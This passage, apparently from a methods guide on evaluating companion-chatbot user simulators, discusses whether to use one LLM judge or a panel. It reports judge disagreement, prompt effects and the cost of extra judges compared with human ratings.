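A panel also guards against a single judge's errors only in the steps where researchers use it. Kwok and colleagues used Phi-4 alone to decide whether each message from the simulated person was as personal as intended. They checked this step with a second model, GPT-4.1, and found similar patterns.

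Running a second judge separately can be more informative than averaging it in. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, which simulates users who reveal deeper feelings only after a chatbot has earned some trust. Each simulated user talks once to a chatbot that listens well and once to one that lectures and touches on sore points. The user scores +1 for revealing deeper feelings only to the good listener, −1 for revealing them only to the bad one, and 0 otherwise. The main outcome is the average score across all simulated users.

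DeepSeek-v4-pro was the main judge, and Claude Opus 4.8 rescored some of the conversations. Changing the judge on those same conversations shifted the main outcome by 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.18), which is like changing the result by one point for one simulated person in ten.

A shift of 0.10 is small compared with the effect of training a simulator. The study's trained reference simulator scored up to 0.53 in Chinese and 0.68 in English, while an untrained model scored 0.09 and 0.14. But the shift is larger than some of the differences between trained versions, such as the 0.08 and 0.05 from removing information about trust during training. If DeepSeek had scored one version and Claude the other, the change of judge could have caused the whole difference. Liu and colleagues used the same judge for both versions in each comparison. When they rescored three versions with Claude,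 neither judge found a clear difference between any two of them.

The judges disagreed more about details. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 sorted 3,000 chatbot turns into eight types of behaviour and chose the same type for only 50.9% of them (a kappa of 0.43).

The judges also disagreed about which simulated user was more human. In a pilot, DeepSeek preferred the researchers' own simulator to GPT-5.3, Claude preferred GPT-5.3, and a third judge gave no clear result. The researchers then showed people 100 pairs of conversations without saying which simulator was which, and these raters chose the researchers' simulator in 205 of 300 judgments. The raters belonged to the project team, so judgments from outsiders would have been better evidence. The researchers turned to human raters because the judges disagreed, and averaging the judges' scores would have hidden that disagreement.

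Prompting the same judge differently can remove some errors. When DeepSeek used one prompt to label both how well the chatbot listened and how much the person disclosed in real conversations, the two were clearly related (a regression coefficient of 0.49). When it labelled them with separate prompts, the coefficient fell to 0.15 and the confidence interval included zero. A panel of judges that each labelled both sides at once might well have repeated the mistake.

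### More judges or more human ratings?

Take the earlier example in which people rate 100 of 2,000 dialogues to correct a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.7 with theirs. Now suppose the developer replaces this judge with the average of five equally good ones whose errors have a correlation of 0.6:

| Ratings and judges | Correlation with people | Equivalent number of human ratings |
|---|---|---|
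| 100 human ratings, one judge | 0.70 | 187 |
| 100 human ratings, five judges | 0.77 | 225 |
| 122 human ratings, one judge | 0.70 | 226 |
| 100 human ratings, five judges with independent errors | 0.91 | 468 |

Four more judges add about as much precision as 22 more human ratings. Huang and colleagues paid about three cents per judged conversation. If each extra judge costs that much, four of them cost $240 for 2,000 dialogues, so the human ratings are cheaper if each costs less than about $11. At ten minutes per dialogue, a rating costs $5 from a rater paid $30 an hour, which is cheaper than adding judges, and about $17 from a clinician paid $100 an hour, which is more expensive.

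This comparison assumes the developer already has 100 human ratings. Without any human ratings, the developer can't tell how far even a very large panel's average is from people's.

One judge is enough if, when checked against human ratings of the same kind of dialogue, it does about as well as the panel and makes similar errors for all the systems being compared. A few dozen ratings may be too few to tell, but a developer who has 100 can test both the single judge and the panel. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight collections of factual claims to choose among four ways of combining votes. A plain majority did best every time, so more elaborate voting rules may add little.

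A panel makes more sense when the developer has too few human ratings to choose a judge, or when the only good judge comes from the same model family as one of the simulators. Otherwise it is usually cheaper to keep one judge and have a second, from another family, rescore a sample. If the second judge ranks the systems differently, people should rate the conversations the two judges disagree on most, plus a random sample for the correction.
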